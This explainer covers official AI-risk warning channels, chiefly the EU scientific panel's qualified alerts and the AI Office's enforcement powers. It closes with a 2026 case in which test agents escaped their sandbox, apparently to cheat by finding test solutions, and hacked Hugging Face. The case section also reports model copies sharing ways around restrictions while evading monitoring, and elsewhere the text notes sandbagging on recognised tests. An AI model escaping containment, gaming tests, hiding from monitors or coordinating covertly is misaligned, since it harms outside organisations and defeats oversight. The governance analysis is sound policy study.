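# Official warning channels for AI risk and their power to compel action

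## What a warning channel is and what it means for a warning to bind

An official warning channel for AI risk is a set route by which a named body warns a named recipient about a danger from artificial intelligence. The body may be a panel of scientists, a government laboratory, or the company that built the system, if a law requires it to report. The recipient is usually a ministry or a regulator. Governments have set up several such channels since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The channels differ a good deal in who may warn and on what evidence, but all of them raise the practical question of whether anyone has to act when an official body warns that an AI model is dangerous.

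A recent warning shows why it is not obvious what it means for a warning to bind. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The post was aimed at "all organisations", meaning everyone with a network to defend, and did not settle what OpenAI had to do. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. This was an appeal, not an order, though Narayan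 also promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

### What the warnings are about

Most of these channels concern general-purpose AI models. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT meet this definition. So do the models behind agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

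Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The scale comes partly from the fact that thousands of firms can build products on the same model, so a fault in it can reach all of them at once. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, specifies four areas of high risk. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

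Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Cabinet Office describes it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. It can happen gradually, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) names some early signs that a reporting system could collect: a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, acquires resources for itself, or avoids the people and programs that monitor it.

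Much of the evidence for a warning comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and in particular whether it could do serious harm if someone asked it to or if it acted on its own. For example, in autumn 2026 AISI tested whether three models could break into Zero Energy, a copy of a well-defended company network that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier test networks, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

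AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so its figures show what the models can do without those safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the figures do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Mehta points to research in which models underperformed on tests that they recognised as tests, and adds that outside evaluators, including national institutes, often get less access to a model than the company's own testers. An evaluation only partly establishes how likely the harm is, so whoever receives a warning based on one still has to judge that likelihood.

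### Who warns whom

In the European Union the recipient is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission recruited to advise the AI Office, may also send it a "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning under Article 90 of the AI Act. AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and tests models mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

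Two channels are international. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarize the evidence. The latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the science for all member states. China uses its general emergency warning system for AI. Laws in the EU and California require developers to send the authorities incident reports, which are notices of certain harmful or dangerous events.

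### Why warnings go unanswered

Other fields have run warning systems for decades, and good warnings have often led to no action. In Somalia, two monitoring units warned of a food crisis for 11 months before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. One of them, FEWS NET, records in *When early warning is not enough* (2012) that they had issued a specific famine warning as early as March. The humanitarian system mobilised only after the declaration. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk*, a Chatham House study, attributes the delay largely to the position of those who received the warnings. Nobody was clearly responsible for responding, since the warnings went to local authorities, national governments, aid agencies and donor states, which had different priorities and weak lines of communication. They acted only when the formal definition of famine was met, which by its nature was too late. Decision-makers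 also faced few consequences for ignoring the warnings. Bailey calls delay "politically rational" for donor governments, which risked criticism if aid was wasted or fell into the hands of the armed group al-Shabaab, and which could hope that another donor would pay. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, finds much the same in the prevention of wars, where mandates are ambiguous and accountability is fragmented.

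An earlier warning does not necessarily make people more likely to act. A tornado warning gives people a few minutes to make a simple choice between staying and leaving, and they tend to leave. A famine warning comes months ahead and requires many parties to plan and negotiate, so each has the time and an excuse to wait for the others. *Managing Famine Risk* calls this the early warning paradox. Warnings about AI models can be of either kind. A model copying itself out of a laboratory requires a decision within hours, while the response to a worrying trend across several years of test results is easy to postpone.

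Not every unanswered warning is a scandal, though. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes the work of Christoph Meyer, a political scientist who asked whether the literature exaggerates how good the ignored warnings were and underrates how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe. The CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) reports a distinction between Type A failures, in which the intelligence service does not detect or communicate a threat, and Type B failures, in which policymakers hear the warning and do not act. False alarms also do damage. *Born to warn*, from the intelligence studies centre KCSI, recalls the American warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. It also offers a sensible standard for success, which is that a warning must get some response from a decision-maker,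 even if that response is a conscious and informed decision to do nothing.

### Two meanings of "binding"

That standard helps clear up confusion about the word "binding". People who ask whether a warning is binding may be asking what the recipient must do when it arrives or what the recipient can make a developer do, and these questions have separate answers.

The recipient of a warning can have one of four levels of duty. At the lowest level, the official has no duty and may file the warning unread. A duty to assess requires the official to examine the warning and form a view, which may stay private. A duty to answer with reasons also requires the official to explain the decision to the people who gave the warning or to the public, which leaves a bad explanation open to criticism. At the highest level, the official must act, whatever he or she thinks of the warning. Only this last duty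 takes the decision away from the recipient. The duties to assess and to answer still allow an official to consider a warning and decline to act on it, which intelligence scholars accept.

The power to compel is the recipient's legal power to force a developer to hand over information, fix a model or withdraw it from the market. A recipient that can compel only the handover of information can find out what went wrong, but it has to persuade the developer to fix or withdraw the model.

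Officials can have a duty to answer a warning without the power to act on it, or the power without the duty, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose scientists in two countries test the same model and find that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a city's water supply. In country A, they write to the technology minister, who by law must publish a reasoned answer within 30 days. The minister agrees with the evidence, publishes an answer on time and asks the company to take the model off sale. The company refuses, and the model stays on sale because no statute gives the minister any power over it. In country B, the scientists write to a regulator that can seize documents, order repairs and ban the model. But no law requires the regulator to read the letter. Its staff are busy and leave the letter unopened, so the model stays on sale there too.

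Country A has a strong duty and no power to compel, and country B has the reverse. The result for the water supply is the same, but the public in A knows about the danger and which company refused to deal with it, while hardly anyone in B knows that the letter exists. To fix its problem, country A would need a new law that gives someone authority over AI companies, which the companies may well fight. Country B could fix much of its problem with a deadline.

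### Owner, trigger, escalation and default outcome

The letter in country B had no owner. An owner is the named person or body that must decide what to do about a warning. The idea is already familiar inside AI companies. The EU's Code of Practice has providers allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people who hold these responsibilities must get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A warning to a government also needs an owner on the government's side. Mehta proposes standing groups of experts for each kind of threat, independent of the companies that report to them, so that everyone knows before an incident who has to respond.

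A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a warning or a response once an event meets it. Triggers have the advantage that nobody has to predict the future. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) compares evaluations under such rules to tripwires rather than forecasts. The large developers have their own triggers. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and according to Constantin, the company judged at launch that GPT-6.2 Astra met it. However, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that such mechanisms still focus on the company's own affairs. When a model crosses a threshold, the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards at that company, but this does not oblige any public authority to act.

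The most important part of a trigger's wording is whether it requires harm to occur first. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that some AI events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), should be treated the same way. They say three conditions together justify this: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. For example, a company may know that a thief has its weights but never learn what the thief does with them.

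Escalation means passing a warning to a higher authority, either because it is serious or because it has gone unanswered. Health law offers a model for serious cases. Countries must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, report it to the WHO within another 24 hours. For AI, Gomez and colleagues devised a scheme that sorts incidents into those that call for international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that officials can discard. When they tried it on ten cases, five called for international coordination, two merited an alert and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Escalating an unanswered warning requires a written record of its arrival, since otherwise nobody can show that it went unanswered. Bailey recommends that organisations formalise how they trigger, escalate, record and justify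 decisions, including decisions not to respond.

The default outcome is what happens if the owner does nothing by the deadline. In most warning systems, the default is that nothing changes, and the early weeks of COVID-19 showed the harm this can do. The WHO declared an international emergency, its highest alert, on 30 January 2020, when it knew of 98 cases outside China. Most countries took no forceful action until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) calls February "a lost month" and attributes the inaction partly to a poor understanding of the threat and partly to a calculation that waiting to see would cost less than acting.

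A law can instead make restriction the default. In Mehta's scheme for AI systems that companies use internally, a dangerous evaluation result can immediately tighten the controls on a system, much as a bank must hold more capital when its loans are riskier. The restrictions would then stay in force if officials did nothing. However, a false alarm would also restrict a harmless system until someone with the authority to lift the restriction looked at the evidence.

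## The EU scientific panel's qualified alert, step by step

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel (Article 68) that can warn the AI Office about general-purpose AI models through a "qualified alert" (Article 90). The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the details, including the vote, the route and the deadline. The AI Office must decide how to respond to each alert, but it does not have to take action, and neither text requires it to explain a decision not to act. If it does act, the Commission's powers extend to taking a model off the EU market.

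### Who sits on the panel

The panel has 60 members, the most the regulation allows. The European Commission appointed them for renewable two-year terms and announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Each EU country gets at least one member if a qualified person applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and the Commission's list has 49. The other 11 come from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio of the International AI Safety Report.

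Members sit as individuals and may not delegate their work. Article 68 of the AI Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone, so they can't take orders from the Commission or their employers. They must also be independent of the AI industry. During their term they may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. That condition leaves some room for harmless contracts, but the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) drops it and starts the ban on the day a candidate applies.

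Neither text excludes people who used to work for a developer. Candidates must declare their relevant jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, along with their larger current investments. The Commission publishes these declarations. This seems a reasonable compromise, since much of the expertise on the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them.

The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The Commission formally makes the appointments on the members' recommendation.

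### A secretariat run by the recipient

The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This is practical because the AI Office's staff know the models and the companies and already handle confidential files. But the arrangement also gives the AI Office influence over the panel in several ways.

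The panel adopts its own rules of procedure by majority vote, but only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The secretariat can therefore block a rule it dislikes, including one about how members vote on alerts. It also identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, and the AI Office may dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules. The Commission pays members for leading or contributing to a task only if the AI Office asked for that task. Members who start work on an alert on their own initiative, which may be the most important work they do, receive at most their travel expenses.

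The AI Office cannot stop an alert, however. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation, members may decide "at any time" to prepare one on their own initiative. Only members vote on the alert, and nobody in the Commission can veto it. The main risk to the panel's independence is therefore that the AI Office delays or discourages alerts. If it wanted fewer of them, it could be slow with paperwork, keep members busy with paid tasks, or propose cumbersome rules. It has some motive to do so, because an alert may suggest that its own supervision has missed something. The Joint Research Centre does not offer much protection, since it is also part of the Commission. The panel is only six months old, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

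### How the panel gets its evidence

Members can base an alert on published research, their own experiments and anything else they have gathered themselves. They can also hold hearings with outsiders such as companies, academics and campaign groups. Only if at least three members ask for a hearing may the chair ask the secretariat to organise it. But much of the best evidence about a model, such as the developer's internal test results, never leaves the company. Serious-incident reports do reach the authorities, but the rules on the panel give its members no right to see them.

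Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information, but it cannot demand documents itself. Under the implementing regulation, a rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task requires the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the request, taking account of the developer's trade secrets. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request and sets the developer's deadline.

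When the answer arrives, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in total, may read it. They get access for a limited time, and the rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. An alert needs 31 votes, so if it relies on such documents, at least 28 of the members who vote for it will not have seen them and must trust their colleagues' account. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it could make cautious experts reluctant to accuse a large company.

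The procedure for alerts that members start themselves also has a gap. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat may request the developer's documents. According to the European Commission's call for experts, the secretariat "may" appoint a rapporteur for an alert after consulting the chair, so it does not have to. The AI Office, as part of the secretariat, cannot prevent members from writing an alert, but it can leave them unable to obtain the best evidence for it if no rapporteur is appointed.

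### What an alert must contain and who must vote for it

Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51, which determine which models count as having systemic risk. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model meets these conditions if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations on numbers. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account factors such as its size and number of users.

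An alert about classification is useful when a model with systemic risk has not been classified as one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, but might fail to do so. A model trained with less computing power might also turn out to be just as capable. The alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

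For either ground the panel needs only "reason to suspect", not proof, and nobody needs to have suffered harm yet. This is a sensible standard for a warning, because the AI Office is much better equipped to check the suspicion. But the words "concrete identifiable" exclude vaguer worries. Article 90 also refers to "a" model, so it does not obviously cover a danger that comes from many models at once, such as a steady rise in hacking ability across the industry. Panel members can still raise such trends in their ordinary advice, but that advice does not start the two-week deadline that an alert does.

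The alert can be short. It must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The regulation does not require a test result, a probability estimate or a recommendation about what the AI Office should do.

Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes in favour, however many members take part. The regulation's preamble justifies this requirement by the "possible implications" of an alert for the developer. This is partly reasonable, because an alert backed by 31 members is harder to dismiss than a letter from one worried scientist, and a series of false alarms would soon damage the panel's credibility. But the panel covers subjects ranging from biological weapons to manipulation. Perhaps only a handful of members can judge a particular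 biological risk, and they have to persuade two dozen colleagues from other fields before the AI Office has to consider it.

The Commission could have set a lower threshold under the Act. Article 68 required it to write rules for "the scientific panel and its members" to issue alerts, and those rules could have let individual members or small groups send one. The Commission chose a majority vote for all alerts. The panel's rules of procedure may make a majority easier to reach, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal typically passes unless members object by a deadline. It is unclear whether silence could count towards the 31 votes. The secretariat has to publish the rules of procedure, but the Commission's web page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentioned neither these rules nor any alert.

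Once the vote has passed, the panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure online interface. The panel can use the same interface to correct, modify or withdraw the alert.

### The two-week deadline

The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks of receiving it in "complete" form. It must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which cover information, evaluations and measures. If it decides to use none of them, it must close the alert.

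The AI Office's two weeks to decide run from its receipt of the complete alert. At any time before its decision, it may ask for additional information to substantiate the alert, which then does not count as complete until the panel has provided that information. The most natural reading is that the two weeks start again when the information arrives. On that reading, the AI Office could ask on the thirteenth day and gain another two weeks, plus the time the panel takes to reply. The regulation does not limit the number of such requests or require the AI Office to show that it needs the information.

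Article 19, on alerts, allows the AI Office to ask "the requesting member" for information to substantiate "the request". But an alert comes from a majority of the panel, so it has no requesting member. Almost the same sentences appear in Article 16, where they make sense because that article covers the panel's requests for information. The Commission seems to have copied the rule for checking those requests into the procedure for urgent warnings, apparently without much thought.

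In its guide to the Act's enforcement, artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that the short deadline makes alerts particularly useful. A deadline does help, but the AI Office may often need more than 14 days, even when it acts in good faith. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A team of that size with other work to do would find it hard to check in 14 days whether, for example, a model can design a toxin. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

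The regulation also does not specify what happens if the AI Office misses the deadline. The alert does not go to a higher authority, and by default, nothing changes.

### "Trigger" and "may"

The AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to investigate after an alert. Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may exercise the powers" to assess the matter once it has informed the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. Recital 163, however, makes an investigation sound automatic, with alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

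Article 90(2) prevails over the recital. A recital is part of a law's preamble and explains its purpose. Judges can use it to interpret an unclear article, but the "may" in Article 90(2) is clear, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The implementing regulation adds a separate duty, under which the AI Office "shall evaluate" each alert and take a decision. If that evaluation counts as a follow-up, the recital is accurate but means less than it seems to. Of the four levels of duty, the AI Office therefore has a duty to assess but no duty to act. The next question is whether it has to answer with reasons.

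### Does the AI Office have to explain itself?

The implementing regulation sets different rules for two kinds of refusal by the AI Office. If the Office refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, Article 16 requires it to notify the panel and give its reasons. The Office must also report regularly to the Board on such requests and its decisions. If it rejects an alert, Article 19 provides only that it "shall close the qualified alert". The article does not mention reasons or a notification, though the panel would presumably see the change in the online interface.

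It is hard to justify giving the panel a right to know why the AI Office refused it a document but not why its warning about a dangerous model led to no action. Confidentiality does not seem to explain the difference, because the reasons for refusing a document could also reveal trade secrets or a confidential investigation, and panel members have a duty to keep such information confidential. The omission may be an oversight. Without reasons, the panel cannot tell whether the AI Office found a flaw in the evidence, thought the risk acceptable or lacked the staff to look into it, so it would struggle to write a better alert next time.

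The Board may not hear about a closed alert either, in which case only a few dozen people would know that the EU's experts had voted to issue one. The AI Office has to inform the Board before launching a measure, but it has no duty to tell the member states about an alert that doesn't lead to one.

The public might not find out about an alert at all, since the better reading of the rules is that the European Commission may publish one but does not have to. Article 12 of the regulation lists what the secretariat must publish: the members' names, their CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the panel's opinions and recommendations, and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. Alerts are not on the list. The arguments for mandatory publication are that an alert is a kind of opinion, since Article 68 includes alerting among the tasks on which the panel advises, and that the panel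 must generally work "in a transparent manner". However, the Commission's call for experts refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts", which suggests that an alert is something separate from an opinion.

Some secrecy makes sense, because an alert that explained how a model helps to make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish in full, and an unproven accusation could harm a company. But the Commission could still disclose that the panel had issued an alert, or publish a summary once it has made its decision. The secretariat does have to publish the conclusions of any hearing that the panel holds while preparing an alert, so the public could learn that the panel was worried about a model but never learn whether it issued an alert or what the AI Office decided.

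### What the Commission can force a developer to do

The law is much stronger where the Commission deals with the developer. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They apply to developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories may therefore not be covered. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

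Christoph describes the powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The conditions for each step come from Article 91, Article 92 and Article 93.

| Power | What the Commission can request | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | The documentation that the Act requires, and other information | The information is necessary to check compliance, or the panel needs it for its work |
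| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including its source code | The AI Office has consulted the Board, and either the documents were not enough to check compliance or it is investigating the systemic risk of a model classified as having one |
| Compliance measures (Article 93) | Steps to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
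| Risk mitigation (Article 93) | Changes that reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level |
| Market measures (Article 93) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |

An alert affects evaluations most directly. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after an alert about a concrete risk, without first showing that the developer's documents were inadequate. This applies only to models with systemic risk, so if the panel warns about a smaller model, the Commission may first have to classify it as one. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, but must check that this does not compromise their other work for the panel. When the AI Office launches any measure after an alert, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors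 from the panel to advise on it.

Under Article 93, the Commission needs a worrying evaluation before it can request mitigation, such as a stronger filter on questions about weapons, but the text sets no such condition for having the whole model withdrawn, a far more drastic step. A developer that refused access to its model could thus prevent the evaluation needed for a mitigation request, but it would still risk losing the EU market. In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because EU measures have to be proportionate and a court would want to know why a milder one was not enough.

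All of these powers take the form of a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure under Article 93. Before deciding, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The 3% limit is lower than the 4% allowed under the EU's data protection law and the 6% allowed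 under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

Fines usually take a long time. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after its powers under the Digital Services Act began, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. Articles 91 to 93 allow a "structured dialogue" before each kind of request and set no time limit for it. If a developer offers, during a dialogue about measures, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and end the case, which may well be the quickest way to get a model fixed.

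The alert procedure does not suit a preference for dialogue, however. After an alert, the AI Office must either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. An informal conversation with the developer is not obviously such a measure. If the AI Office wanted to start with a conversation, it might have to close the alert without giving the panel reasons, even though it was working on the problem.

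The Commission can use its powers without an alert. In autumn 2026, for example, the panel contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about the model's developer. An alert adds a formal vote by independent experts and a deadline for the AI Office's decision.

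### A worked example

Suppose that early in 2027 some panel members suspect that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The model already counts as having systemic risk. Its developer had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in 2026.

The secretariat appoints a rapporteur, who wants to see the developer's test results. On Monday 11 January, 20 of the 60 members authorise a request for the results, and the rapporteur sends it to the AI Office. The AI Office has until 25 January to decide and agrees on the last day. The Commission gives the developer three weeks to provide them, and the results arrive on 15 February. The rapporteur and two contributors study them and draft an alert.

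The panel votes on Monday 1 March. Thirty-one members vote in favour, 12 vote against and 17 do not vote. The alert passes with the minimum number of votes it needs, and the panel sends it the same day, so the AI Office's deadline is Monday 15 March. On Friday 12 March the AI Office asks how the developer's testers chose their questions. The alert is now incomplete and the deadline no longer applies. The panel needs three weeks to answer, partly because only three of its members may look at the documents. It replies on Friday 2 April, which makes the new deadline Friday 16 April.

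By then, the AI Office has had the warning for 46 days instead of 14, and 95 days have passed since the rapporteur first asked for the test results, all without anyone breaking a rule. If the AI Office asked another question on 15 April and the panel answered a week later, the deadline would move again, to 6 May, and the model would be on sale the whole time.

On 16 April the AI Office can close the alert without giving the panel reasons or telling the Board or the public. Suppose it instead decides to evaluate the model. It informs and consults the Board, and the Commission asks the developer for access by a set date. The developer refuses, so the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its defence and decides on a fine before the end of 2027.

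The maximum fine is 3% of the company's €20 billion turnover, or €600 million, which is about 11 days of sales. The Commission could set a lower amount, since it must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their turnover. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover.

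Even after the developer paid the fine, the Commission would have to make a separate request under Article 93 to get the model off the EU market. If the developer ignored that request too, the penalty under Article 101 would be another fine.

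## The first test of the EU rules: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

The first serious case arose a few weeks before the Commission could use these powers. In early July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, another American developer, then discovered that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission has since sent both companies formal requests for information, which include questions from the scientific panel. No qualified alert is on record. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

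### What happened

OpenAI had reduced its models' safety restrictions to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to TechTimes's *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They reached the internet and spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes they were trying to cheat on the test. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted the solutions.

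The damage seems to have been limited. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a small set of internal datasets and several credentials. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records no theft of customer data. But the agents also got into the computing resources of a Modal Labs customer.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in response to the news. TechTimes reports that it found six problematic runs across three incidents. They involved three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model, although some later news reports mention only one. The models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the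 machines as isolated. In the most serious incident, malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 real computers. The research model stopped unprompted after identifying its target as real.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. In mid-July it published a blog post attributing the attack to an autonomous AI agent. According to the German broadcaster DW, co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. IAPP notes that Hugging Face also alerted the authorities before it knew whose agent it was, but does not name those authorities.

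OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it, but it had seen an earlier sign of trouble. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to the talk, copies of the model had been sharing ways around their restrictions with one another. OpenAI stopped this, but a model that was still running revived the practice within two days, which eventually led to the break-in. Küsters adds that the monitoring system designed to catch such behaviour did not detect it.

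The Commission learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI. On 31 July, Reuters quoted Commission officials as saying that both companies had informed them of the incidents privately before making them public (Foo, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three Anthropic incidents | Anthropic discovered it only in July | TechTimes |
| Early July | OpenAI's models are inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI says it was unaware | TechTimes, HSF Kramer |
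| Mid-July | Hugging Face publishes its blog post | The public and some authorities, but not whose agent it was | DW, IAPP |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission privately | The Commission | Foo |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges the breach | The public | TechTimes |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and suspends its hacking tests | Anthropic | TechTimes |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected | The three organisations | TechTimes |
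| By 30 July | Anthropic informs the Commission privately | The Commission | Foo |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its three incidents | The public | Foo |

TechTimes dates Anthropic's announcement to 31 July, but Reuters reported that it came on the Thursday, which was 30 July.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained publicly that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials' account contradicts him if he meant OpenAI's post of 21 July. But OpenAI apparently did not know about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it, so it could not have warned the Commission before then. Unless Hugging Face's alert to the authorities reached the AI Office, which supervises AI models for the EU, the office may well have first heard of the attack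 from Hugging Face's blog post.

Benifei's wider point is stronger, because the AI Office depended on companies to tell it about incidents and they did not always do so formally. On 11 September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a weakness.

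Reports conflict about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents turned a German-language wiki into a message board for themselves. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed its report late, but the two articles do not settle the matter. According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered the incident, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

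### A small office with new powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about a month after the break-in. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025. TechTimes argues that the Commission can now enforce them back to that date, but no court has yet tested this interpretation.

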